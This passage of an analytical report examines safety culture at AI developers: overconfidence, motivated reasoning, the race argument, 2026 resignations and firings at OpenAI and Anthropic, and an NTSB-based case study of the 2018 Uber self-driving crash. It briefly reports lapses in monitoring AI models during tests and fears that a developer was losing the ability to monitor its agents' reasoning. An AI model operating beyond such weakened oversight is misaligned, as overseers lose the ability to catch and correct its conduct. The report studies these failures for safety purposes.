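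Silbey thinks culture emerges from what people do and can't be used as a tool to prevent accidents. This goes too far if it means managers can't change safety habits at all, because the supervisors in Zohar's experiment changed theirs and minor injuries fell. But Zohar changed the behaviour of people with authority, which fits Silbey's emphasis on power. Vaughan's account of NASA also supports part of each view, since the engineers sincerely shared beliefs about how much damage was acceptable but had formed them under pressure over money and schedules.

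### Testing whether culture matters

To treat culture as a cause, researchers would have to define it without reference to accidents, measure it before any accidents happen, and compare teams with similar deadlines, budgets and powers to stop work. If teams with a better safety culture still paused more often after an unclear alert, culture would explain a difference that incentives did not. Stronger evidence would come from changing how managers respond to warnings in some randomly chosen teams but not others, as Zohar did with supervisors.

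There are too few companies for this kind of comparison, so researchers would have to compare teams. If safety climate predicted unsafe decisions about as well as it predicts injuries, they would need about 130 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting the link. They would also have to count something more common than disasters, such as how often staff continue after an alert without finding its cause. Developers' automatic logs could provide this count.

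An outside body could ask staff whether their manager would support them if they stopped a run over a false alarm, or whether colleagues skip safety checks before a launch. It would have to keep the answers anonymous, and repeat the survey regularly so that it had results from before any accident. It is unclear whether any AI developer has published such a survey. Companies often keep staff surveys private, and the public dispute over OpenAI has relied mainly on incidents and accounts from former staff. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to promote a healthy risk culture, but a regulator would struggle to check this without some way to measure that culture.

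Publishing the scores could make them less reliable, since staff who own shares might not want to embarrass the company. If their bonuses depended on the results, managers would also have a reason to improve the answers without improving the safety culture.

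## What individuals believe, gain and dare to say

Two engineers with the same manager, deadline and shares can respond differently to the same alert. Overconfidence might lead one to trust a test environment that nobody has seriously tried to break out of, while motivated reasoning might lead the other to accept whichever explanation lets the launch go ahead. Someone who sees the danger may still not feel responsible for it, which can be a sign of what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. Someone who does feel responsible may still keep quiet out of fear, or because speaking up seems pointless.

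### Misjudging a danger or keeping quiet about it

Psychologists often test for overconfidence by asking people for a range that they are, for example, 98% sure contains the right answer. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tried this with business students, the true value fell outside the range about 43% of the time instead of 2%. Executives may do little better. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from senior finance executives, and the market's return fell inside their 80% ranges only 36% of the time. One crash makes many such forecasts wrong at once, so the figure may not carry over to engineers judging their own software. But engineers working on a new kind of AI model also get little feedback that could correct them before something goes wrong.

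The best evidence on motivated reasoning comes from an experiment that varied only the point at which people learned what was in their interest. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of participants the same documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both could earn a bonus by correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. When participants knew their roles before they read the documents, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Because accurate guesses earned a bonus, participants probably reported what they believed. Like the participants who knew their roles first, staff at an AI developer nearly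 always know which test result would allow a launch before they read the results.

Bandura described eight ways in which people with ordinary moral standards avoid applying them to their own conduct. For example, they may tell themselves that the harm serves a good cause, that others do worse, or that their own part was small. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s suggest that people are more willing to take part in harm when their own part is smaller. An experimenter told participants to give a man what seemed to be increasingly severe electric shocks. Of the 40 participants who pressed the switch themselves, 26 continued to the highest level, compared with 37 of 40 who only helped with the procedure while somebody else pressed it. The comparison is only suggestive, because Milgram ran these versions at different times and some participants doubted that the shocks were real.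 But most people at an AI developer also have a supporting role, such as preparing data or maintaining the computers.

People overestimate how readily they would speak up. In *To Defy or Not to Defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) asked 149 students to write a message persuading others to join an experiment. The students were told that the experiment had made earlier participants panic and hallucinate, and they could report the researcher anonymously to an ethics committee. About 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% made a report. When the researchers described the situation to another 138 students, 65% predicted that they would report it and 4% that they would comply.

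That experiment can't separate fear of retaliation from the belief that reporting is futile, but case histories provide some evidence of both. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 whistleblowers at random from lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each appeared in 40% to 80% of cases. Employers retaliated in at least 57% of cases, so the fear was realistic. The sample includes only well-known people who eventually spoke, so it provides little evidence of how often others stayed silent. The distinction between fear and futility matters because legal protection may help an employee who fears retaliation but does nothing for one who expects managers to ignore the report.

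### "If we stop, someone less careful will win"

Many people at AI developers believe the technology is dangerous but build it anyway because they think someone worse would otherwise build it first. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its commitment to pause. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, described this belief among colleagues when he resigned in September 2026. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but thought nobody else would act responsibly.

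The argument can be valid. Let c be the chance of a disaster if the careful developer wins the race and r the chance if its rival wins. The careful developer wins with probability p if it continues and q if it stops. Its presence may also speed up the race, which adds d to the chance of disaster whoever wins. Continuing makes the world safer only if

(p − q)(r − c) > d.

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% if the careful developer wins and 20% if its rival does. By continuing, the careful developer raises its chance of winning from zero to 40%, which lowers the overall risk by 4 percentage points. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, it should continue if that adds 2 points to the risk but stop if it adds 5, even though it is twice as safe as its rival.

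People often use the argument without estimating any of these numbers. For everyday decisions, the most important number is p − q, the difference a choice makes to who wins. It might be 40 percentage points for leaving the industry but a tenth of a point for pausing a test for two days. With the same risks as before, the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 10,000. So even if the argument justifies staying in the race, it gives developers very little reason to ignore an alert.

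The argument also sets no limit on how dangerous the careful developer may become. It could still favour continuing if the developer's own AI had a 49% chance of causing a disaster and the rival's had 50%. The rival doesn't have to be real, because people can always imagine a worse one. If three developers each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong. The experiment with the lawsuit gives us reason to distrust these estimates, since the people making them have usually already decided to stay. In Bandura's terms, they may be excusing their own conduct by comparing it with something worse.

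Coxon objected that the argument leaves out better options. He thought developers should be extraordinarily confident that no safer path existed before they accepted the race, and he was optimistic that US companies could agree on a pace. If such an agreement is possible, comparing "we win" with "they win" is misleading. But a developer that has tried and failed to reach one faces the original choice again, so the strength of the objection depends on how likely coordination is.

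Individuals use the same reasoning about their own jobs. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) describes an engineer who turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired someone else. The engineer then thought it might have been better to take the job and do it badly. In other cases, the person who left was hard to replace and the project probably ended. Whether someone else would do the work is a factual question, and the answer is different for a junior programmer than for one of the few people who know how to train a leading model.

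### What stops people from acting

Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them about their ethical concerns at work. Money was a common obstacle to objecting, particularly for people with families to support. Engineers on US work visas could have to leave the country if they lost their jobs and did not quickly find another. Some described hostile managers, but others found it harder to object because their boss was friendly.

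Engineers were most successful when they objected to something small or could afford to lose their jobs. Managers gladly fixed a bug in construction crane software because the bug also threatened the company. An engineer who refused to rush out a hospital update told the manager to discipline or fire him, and the managers reconsidered whether they needed the update. People who objected to their company's whole business rarely got anywhere. The study's participants volunteered because they had a story to tell, so it shows what can stop people but not how often it does.

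People whose job is to raise concerns face similar problems. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees' coworkers were usually friendly and willing in principle, but managers resisted anything that might delay a launch. One intern had to prove that keeping a harmful feature would cost the company more than fixing it, and never saw anyone manage to prove this. The same intern had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to build the relationships this work depends on. Another interviewee left a company because he expected to have to blow the whistle without protection. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the most constrained employees may be missing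 from the study.

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 123 software practitioners said that their software had ethical issues. About 61% felt that their employer valued their opinions on these issues, while a quarter felt able to intervene rarely or never. In a 2024 survey of 421 developers, more than half said they had regretted the social effects of a project at their current company. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), 74% said they would build a feature that restricted some freedoms, such as a security tool that monitors citizens. Some may have feared for their jobs, but others may have thought such a tool was justified.

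Many people see no concern to raise, so they never have to decide whether to speak up. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) examined an organisation with well-designed procedures for responsible AI (RAI), where staff outside the RAI team largely ignored the assessment forms. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said there were none, an answer that better protection for whistleblowers would not have changed.

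Most of this research concerns privacy, fairness, surveillance or military work at ordinary software companies. The evidence from leading AI developers is thinner. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal by campaigners for whistleblowers, describes interviews suggesting that many of these developers' staff don't know, understand or trust their employers' internal reporting channels. The campaigners have a stake in this finding, and they don't say how many staff it applies to.

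### Leaving, speaking up and staying in 2026

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it or try to change it from within. Loyal employees put off leaving and may therefore put more effort into complaining, but loyalty can also lead them to tolerate problems.

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report by Frenkel and colleagues, published on September 29, 2026, the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the company added no new security measures. Two employees also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took all such reports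 seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. The two cases differ in timing as well as in the executives' willingness to listen. By September, OpenAI had suffered a public disaster, which made a cautious decision much easier to defend. When the emails were sent, anyone arguing for caution could point only to a possible danger.

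In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he gave no specific reason, though he wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Neither resignation is direct evidence that a particular safety decision was wrong.

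Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, drew far more attention when he resigned on September 8. His posts accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Neither company responded immediately, but Anthropic had recently said it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he found Anthropic's efforts sincere but had concluded that no company could build such AI systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

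Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed at the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Someone who says this under their own name while still working there has more to lose than someone who has left, which makes the statement more credible. Hubinger's freedom to say it also reflects somewhat well on Anthropic.

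**Acting together.** One employee who objects is easy to ignore or replace. In another version of Milgram's experiment, two other people, secretly working with the experimenter, refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 participants then continued to the highest shock.

AI staff had begun to organise before Coxon left. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. The signatories wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the letter easier to sign. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, list Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories.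 Both companies welcomed the letter, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. An employee takes little risk by signing the same letter as the boss, so the letter is better evidence of shared concern than of dissent.

In September some staff went further and urged their executives to pause development. The Irish Times also reported on the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aimed to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Pressure from staff may have hastened both statements, though Amodei had already signed the July letter. Neither man promised that his company would slow down alone.

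In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also mentioned a "breach of trust" but did not explain it.

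Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of OpenAI's staff probably can't either. If employees think there is even a one-in-three chance that the company fired their colleagues for speaking to outsiders, many will speak to outsiders less. OpenAI may have had good reasons for keeping the details private, but as a result staff have to guess what they are allowed to say.

By November, many staff were telling reporters things they would not say in public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Some feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements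 that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when this was costly, and pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

### Who remains

Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives an organisation of its most determined critics. Suppose eight members of a team are worried about a launch, and each has a 20% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 83%. If five of the eight resign and people who are not worried replace them, it falls to 49%. It falls further if people are less willing to object when they have fewer allies.

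Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, said that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He described those who left as "individually giving up". His figures don't show whether the departures made later decisions less safe. Two of the most senior people to leave, Jan Leike and John Schulman, joined Anthropic, a competitor. Departures can therefore make developers differ more from one another without making the whole industry less cautious.

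The threat of leaving can also make a company safer. People who can train or secure a leading model are scarce, and their employers don't want rivals to hire them. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear that staff will conclude they are "the bad guys". An engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues similarly said that managers may give way if they risk losing a large group of employees. Employees have this power only while they still work at the company and are ready to leave. Their power may also decline if companies automate AI research, which the July letter says the leading companies believe they are close to doing. A company that needs fewer researchers has less reason to fear their departure.

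Staff can also use their power against caution. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding his return, and he was soon back. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that Kokotajlo, Leike and two other safety-minded employees appear not to have signed. The board's main complaint was about Altman's honesty, so those who signed were not necessarily opposing safety. But their revolt was the clearest display of staff power at any AI developer, and it forced out most of the directors who had tried to restrain Altman.

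### How far to trust insiders

People who resign or talk to reporters are not a random sample of staff. If 10% of a company's staff are very worried, and they are ten times as likely as their colleagues to speak to a journalist, just over half of the journalist's sources will be very worried. Two dozen sources can therefore establish that serious doubts exist at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not how common they are. In addition, some of the people Mills quotes work outside the two companies.

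Employees who stay may also slant their accounts because they own shares, fear dismissal, or want to believe that they are doing good work. Anonymity makes it safer for sources to be frank, but harder for readers to judge whether they were in a position to know. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they belong to the same group chats, because they may be repeating one another.

Insiders' accounts of what they saw are a different kind of evidence from their predictions. The New York Times reporters read messages about the ignored warnings, so that account does not depend only on memory. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is an expert's opinion about something nobody has observed. Working at a developer gives someone better information about its models and deadlines, but it doesn't make a forecast of human extinction reliable.

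### What speaking costs

Companies have sometimes made it expensive for employees to criticise them. The Information reports that until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested shares. Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity so that he could speak. OpenAI dropped the policy after it became public.

Internal channels are easier to use, but staff have to trust them. OpenAI's internal channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework only 25% for speak-up culture because the framework promised neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. The score measures what the framework promises, and staff may be treated better or worse in practice.

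The law can also make it safer to speak up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that US whistleblower protections are generally weaker in private companies, where most leading models are built. Many unsafe decisions break no law, so it also matters which kinds of report are protected. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) lists several statutes that protect people who report a serious danger in good faith. California's SB 53 now gives some AI staff this protection and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but its special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify.

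Even a perfect law would mainly reduce the fear of speaking up. The two OpenAI employees emailed executives about monitoring, and Frenkel and colleagues do not report that the company punished them, but it did not act on their warning.

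## How investigators trace one accident through every level

Insiders' accounts seldom show how causes at every level combined to produce a single accident. The fullest public record that does this for an AI developer covers the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by one of Uber's self-driving test cars in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. The crash happened more than four years before ChatGPT launched, but a public body with legal powers investigated it, from the driver's phone to the state's rules.

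### The crash

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An employee, called the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was travelling at about 44 mph when Herzberg, 49, pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

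- **5.6 seconds before impact**, the car's radar detected Herzberg. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and later as a bicycle. At each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing.
- **1.2 seconds before impact**, the software identified an emergency. Avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed it to use, and it did nothing for a second, as Uber had designed it to.
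- **0.2 seconds before impact**, it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually.
- **0.02 seconds before impact**, the operator started to steer left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, and she glanced down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

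### Causes at each level

Uber had delayed the software's emergency response because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent a crash, not just make it less severe. Uber also had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to watch for them.

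The Volvo came with collision warning and emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving, because Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority. Both problems were therefore solvable, but Uber had started testing on public roads without solving them.

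Until the autumn of 2017, two employees rode in each Uber test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made recording easier. The company told investigators that this change allowed it to increase the number of test cars.

Uber had a camera pointing at each operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos unless someone had reported a problem. They caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so managers had reason to suspect that others were doing the same. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Watching ten minutes of video of each operator every week would have taken each supervisor about 2 hours and 40 minutes a week. These checks might not have caught this operator, since nobody knows how often she had used her phone on earlier trips.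 The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever checked her videos, and Uber had given her an award for her performance a few months earlier.

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test a self-driving car if someone was inside it. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to submit reports on their own safety but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16, while California alone had given test permits to 62 developers.

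The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure "to monitor the driving environment" and the driving software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with operators' overreliance on automation as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The finding doesn't mention NHTSA, although elsewhere the investigators called the agency's process for safety reports inadequate.

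Dobbe reports Leveson's objection that investigators are too quick to blame operators, and starting with the operator invites that objection. The investigators' own evidence partly supports it. They cite research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and miss more failures when failures are rare. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. But she knew that Uber banned phones, and following a television show is more deliberate than letting attention drift. She made a bad choice, and Uber could have predicted that some of its operators would make it.

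### Layered defences

Investigators using Reason's model of layered defences list the barriers that should have prevented the harm and find out why each one failed. Six barriers could have protected Herzberg: Uber's software, Volvo's emergency brakes, the operator, a second operator, supervisors who checked the videos, and a state official who reviewed the test plans.

By March 2018 Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking in its test cars, removed the second operator from each car and left most of the videos of its operators unwatched. Arizona had never asked for a test plan. That left the software and one operator to prevent a crash, and because Uber had designed the software to rely on the operator in an emergency, the remaining protection depended on that person's attention.

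The operator looked down about a third of the time. If a colleague in the next seat had looked away just as often but independently, both would have been looking away only about 12% of the time. The colleague might also have discouraged her from watching television, although two people can grow complacent together.

The gaps in Uber's safety barriers had a common origin, because Uber repeatedly removed a safeguard and relied on the operator to make up for it. The usual picture of the Swiss cheese model, in which holes in the slices happen to line up, therefore fits this case poorly. An investigator who looked at each barrier separately might conclude that Uber had made several unrelated mistakes.

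### AcciMap

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced the AcciMap in 1997 to show how decisions made far from an accident help cause it. An AcciMap is a diagram of levels, with government at the top and the physical surroundings at the bottom. The analyst writes each decision, action or event in a box at the level where it occurred, then draws arrows from causes to effects.

One line of arrows for this crash could start in California. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, describes how regulators there revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in a dispute over whether the company needed a permit. Arizona's governor then encouraged Uber to test in his state. Because Arizona did not require an application, no official had to examine how Uber would keep a lone operator alert.

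Another line could start with the competition to build the first fully self-driving car. Uber wanted more test cars on the road, so it put one operator in each car instead of two, and nobody else was there to notice the operator's phone. Uber linked the single operator to the number of cars. The link between the number of cars and competition is plausible, but neither Stanton and colleagues nor the NTSB documents it, and an AcciMap would show both links with the same kind of arrow.

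### STAMP

Leveson's method, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A thermostat can keep a room warm only if it can switch on the heating, has a working thermometer and is set up for the kind of heater it controls. A controller, meaning any person, machine or organisation responsible for safety, likewise needs the authority to act, feedback about what is happening and a correct picture of the system. Investigators examine every controller, from the car to the government, to find which of these each one lacked.

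| Controller | What it lacked |
|---|---|
| Uber's software | A correct picture, because it kept discarding Herzberg's earlier positions, and the authority to brake hard just to soften a crash |
| The operator | Feedback, because the first alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and probably a correct picture of how far she could trust the software |
| Supervisors | Feedback, because they rarely watched the videos |
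| Uber's managers | A correct picture of the risks, because they had no safety plan and no safety specialist in charge |
| Arizona | Feedback, because developers did not have to describe their plans |
| NHTSA | Feedback, because safety reports were voluntary |

STAMP helps show that different controllers needed different remedies. Arizona already had the authority to stop Uber's tests, as its governor showed by suspending them eight days after the crash. But until then, the state had no routine way of learning how Uber ran them.

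The method also suits the kind of accident Kroll and colleagues describe, in which nothing breaks. Uber's software recorded no sensor or system faults during the trip, and it delayed braking as its designers intended.

### Eight methods applied to one crash

Stanton and colleagues applied eight methods to the Uber crash to help choose one for a proposed road accident investigation body in the UK. The methods included AcciMap, HFACS (a classification scheme based on Reason's model) and a version of STAMP.

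| Method | How it describes an accident | What it brought out in this one |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Linked decisions from government to street | 39 decisions, actions and events, after a separate map had identified 19 actors |
| STAMP | Controllers at each level | Failures at every level, mostly of control and less often of feedback |
| HFACS | Types of failure, from unsafe acts up to the organisation | An overloaded operator and a company that had not looked for risky behaviour |
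| Fault tree | Combinations of events that produce the accident | Repetitive work, eight-hour shifts alone and complacency as likely reasons for the phone use |
| Bow-tie | Threats and the barriers against them | No barrier that worked |
| STEP | A timeline for each person or object | The order of events on the night |
| FRAM | Everyday functions that can vary too much | 7 of 13 functions that did not work as expected |
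| EAST | Networks of tasks, information and people or objects | 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information and 5 of 19 people or objects that performed poorly |

The methods gave similar accounts of most of what happened in and around the car, but differed in how much they covered beyond it. Stanton and colleagues judged that only AcciMap and STAMP covered all the levels up to government. An investigator using only the standard version of HFACS could finish without a recommendation for Arizona, while the AcciMap led to 21 possible recommendations across eight levels, including permits for tests on public roads.

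They recommended Rasmussen's method, AcciMap, which had scored best overall. But they took two of their four sets of criteria from Rasmussen's work, which gave AcciMap an advantage, as they partly acknowledge. The RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) also describes the comparison as a matter of expert judgement. In the researchers' favour, they did not choose EAST, which one of them had helped to create.

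**Results may depend on the analyst.** Stanton and colleagues warn that analysts choose which actors to include in an AcciMap, and that two analysts may produce different maps because there is no standard list of categories. They also found little evidence on the reliability or validity of most of the methods. Their study could not measure how much results vary between analysts, because the same team carried out all eight analyses. Measuring this variation would require several teams to apply one method separately to the same evidence.

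The study shows how much the results depend on the facts available. Stanton and colleagues worked from a short preliminary report and news articles, before the NTSB had finished its investigation. They believed the road was unlit and recommended better lighting, among other changes. NTSB investigators visited the site at night and found the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for the operator to see her.

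Stanton and colleagues attributed the failure to brake to Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's system. The final investigation found that Uber had also made a separate decision to delay braking in its own software. Stanton and colleagues' STAMP analysis stated that SAE, an engineering standards body, had no standards for testing automated vehicles on the road, but SAE had published guidelines in 2015 that covered the training and oversight of operators.

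The unwatched videos might also have changed the STAMP result, because the failure to watch them was a serious failure of feedback, the kind of failure that Stanton and colleagues had found to be less common. Applying eight methods to the same early evidence could not correct these errors, and agreement between the methods could make the mistaken findings look more certain than they were.

### What the methods cannot show

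All three main methods can show that a factor was present and how it might have led to the crash, but not how much it mattered or whether Herzberg would have survived without it. In the abstract of *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon describe the wider influences as "necessary for the collision to occur", but an arrow on a diagram cannot establish that they were necessary.

The fault tree has the same assumption built into its structure. Stanton and colleagues joined every factor with "and", so in the tree the accident could not have happened if any one factor had been absent. For example, the tree implies that Herzberg would not have crossed there if the warning signs had been larger. This may be true, but nobody tested it, and the researchers thought people might ignore signs on such a convenient route.

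Investigators can test some of these claims with simulations and track tests. Volvo simulated the crash with its own safety systems switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the conditions on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially. Together, these tests are good evidence that leaving Volvo's automatic braking on would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

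Uber ran a simulation with its newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. This is weaker evidence because Uber ran the test itself and had developed the software after learning about the crash.

No comparable experiment can show what would have happened if Uber had had a better safety culture or Arizona had required an application. An official reviewing the application might have insisted on a second operator, or might have approved Uber's plans without noticing the problem. Uber's later changes cannot show this either, because if its cars then had fewer accidents, nobody could say which change was responsible. Uber brought back the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time, created a safety department and rewrote its software, but it also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph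 and confined the tests to a one-mile loop.

### Powers and access

The NTSB could examine so many levels because Congress gave it a broad mandate to investigate transport accidents, including how government agencies performed. It can also subpoena witnesses and evidence. The NTSB does not assign blame, and courts cannot use its reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide mistakes from it. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department took part in the investigation as formal parties.

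Uber supplied a large set of data from the car, a replay of what the sensors had detected, and records of its training, discipline and policies. Its cooperation may have mattered as much as any legal power, although a company is probably more willing to cooperate with an agency that can compel it to.

Investigators could also check what people told them. The operator said she had put her personal phone away and was using Uber's tablet just before the crash. Data from the tablet showed no activity at that time, and records police obtained from streaming companies showed the television show playing throughout the trip.

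Outsiders have had much less access to developers of language models. METR and Redwood Research's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the company's staff had responded. The two groups therefore could not check an employee's account of June 27 against messages sent that night, the way the NTSB checked the operator's account against her phone records. The assessors who now work inside OpenAI have broader access, but it too depends on agreements with the company.

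State attorneys general can demand documents from AI developers, as Alabama's did after the break-in. But attorneys general are looking for violations of the law, so employees and their lawyers have good reason to say as little as possible. For accidents involving language models, no US body appears to have the same combination of legal powers, independence and a duty to learn instead of blame.

Such a body would need to work faster than the NTSB did in this case. The NTSB's final report came 20 months after the crash and 11 months after Uber resumed testing. Investigators had discussed safety problems with Uber before the report came out, which made the delay less harmful. An AI developer could train and replace several models in 20 months, so early findings would matter even more.

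The NTSB also cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. It urged NHTSA to require safety reports and evaluate them. In a December 2019 letter, the NTSB (2019) could only ask for a response within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied on March 6. When the investigation ended, Arizona still had not changed its rules, and other developers could test their cars there just as Uber had.

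## How causes at different levels interact

Investigators found causes of the Uber crash ranging from the operator's phone use to Arizona's rules, but could not say how much each mattered. More evidence would have helped only partly, because causes can change each other's effects. Uber's lack of a safety plan probably mattered more because Arizona never asked to see one. Researchers use the term "cross-level effect" when a factor at one level changes the size or direction of another level's effect.

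### Five ways to combine

The causes of unsafe decisions can combine in five ways:

- Causes add up when each produces its own unsafe decisions and has no influence on the others. If tight launch dates lead a product team to make three unsafe decisions a year, and overconfidence leads a research team to make two, the developer makes five.
- One cause can amplify another. Competition tempts managers to continue, and they can give in more easily when test results are unclear. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, made a similar point in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He said that how long developers' slowdowns lasted would depend both on market pressures and on how hard it was to verify that models were aligned.
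- One cause can work through another. Competition reached OpenAI's product staff in October 2025 as a target for daily users.
- One cause can block another. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model while its rivals carried on, because its own safety framework required this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
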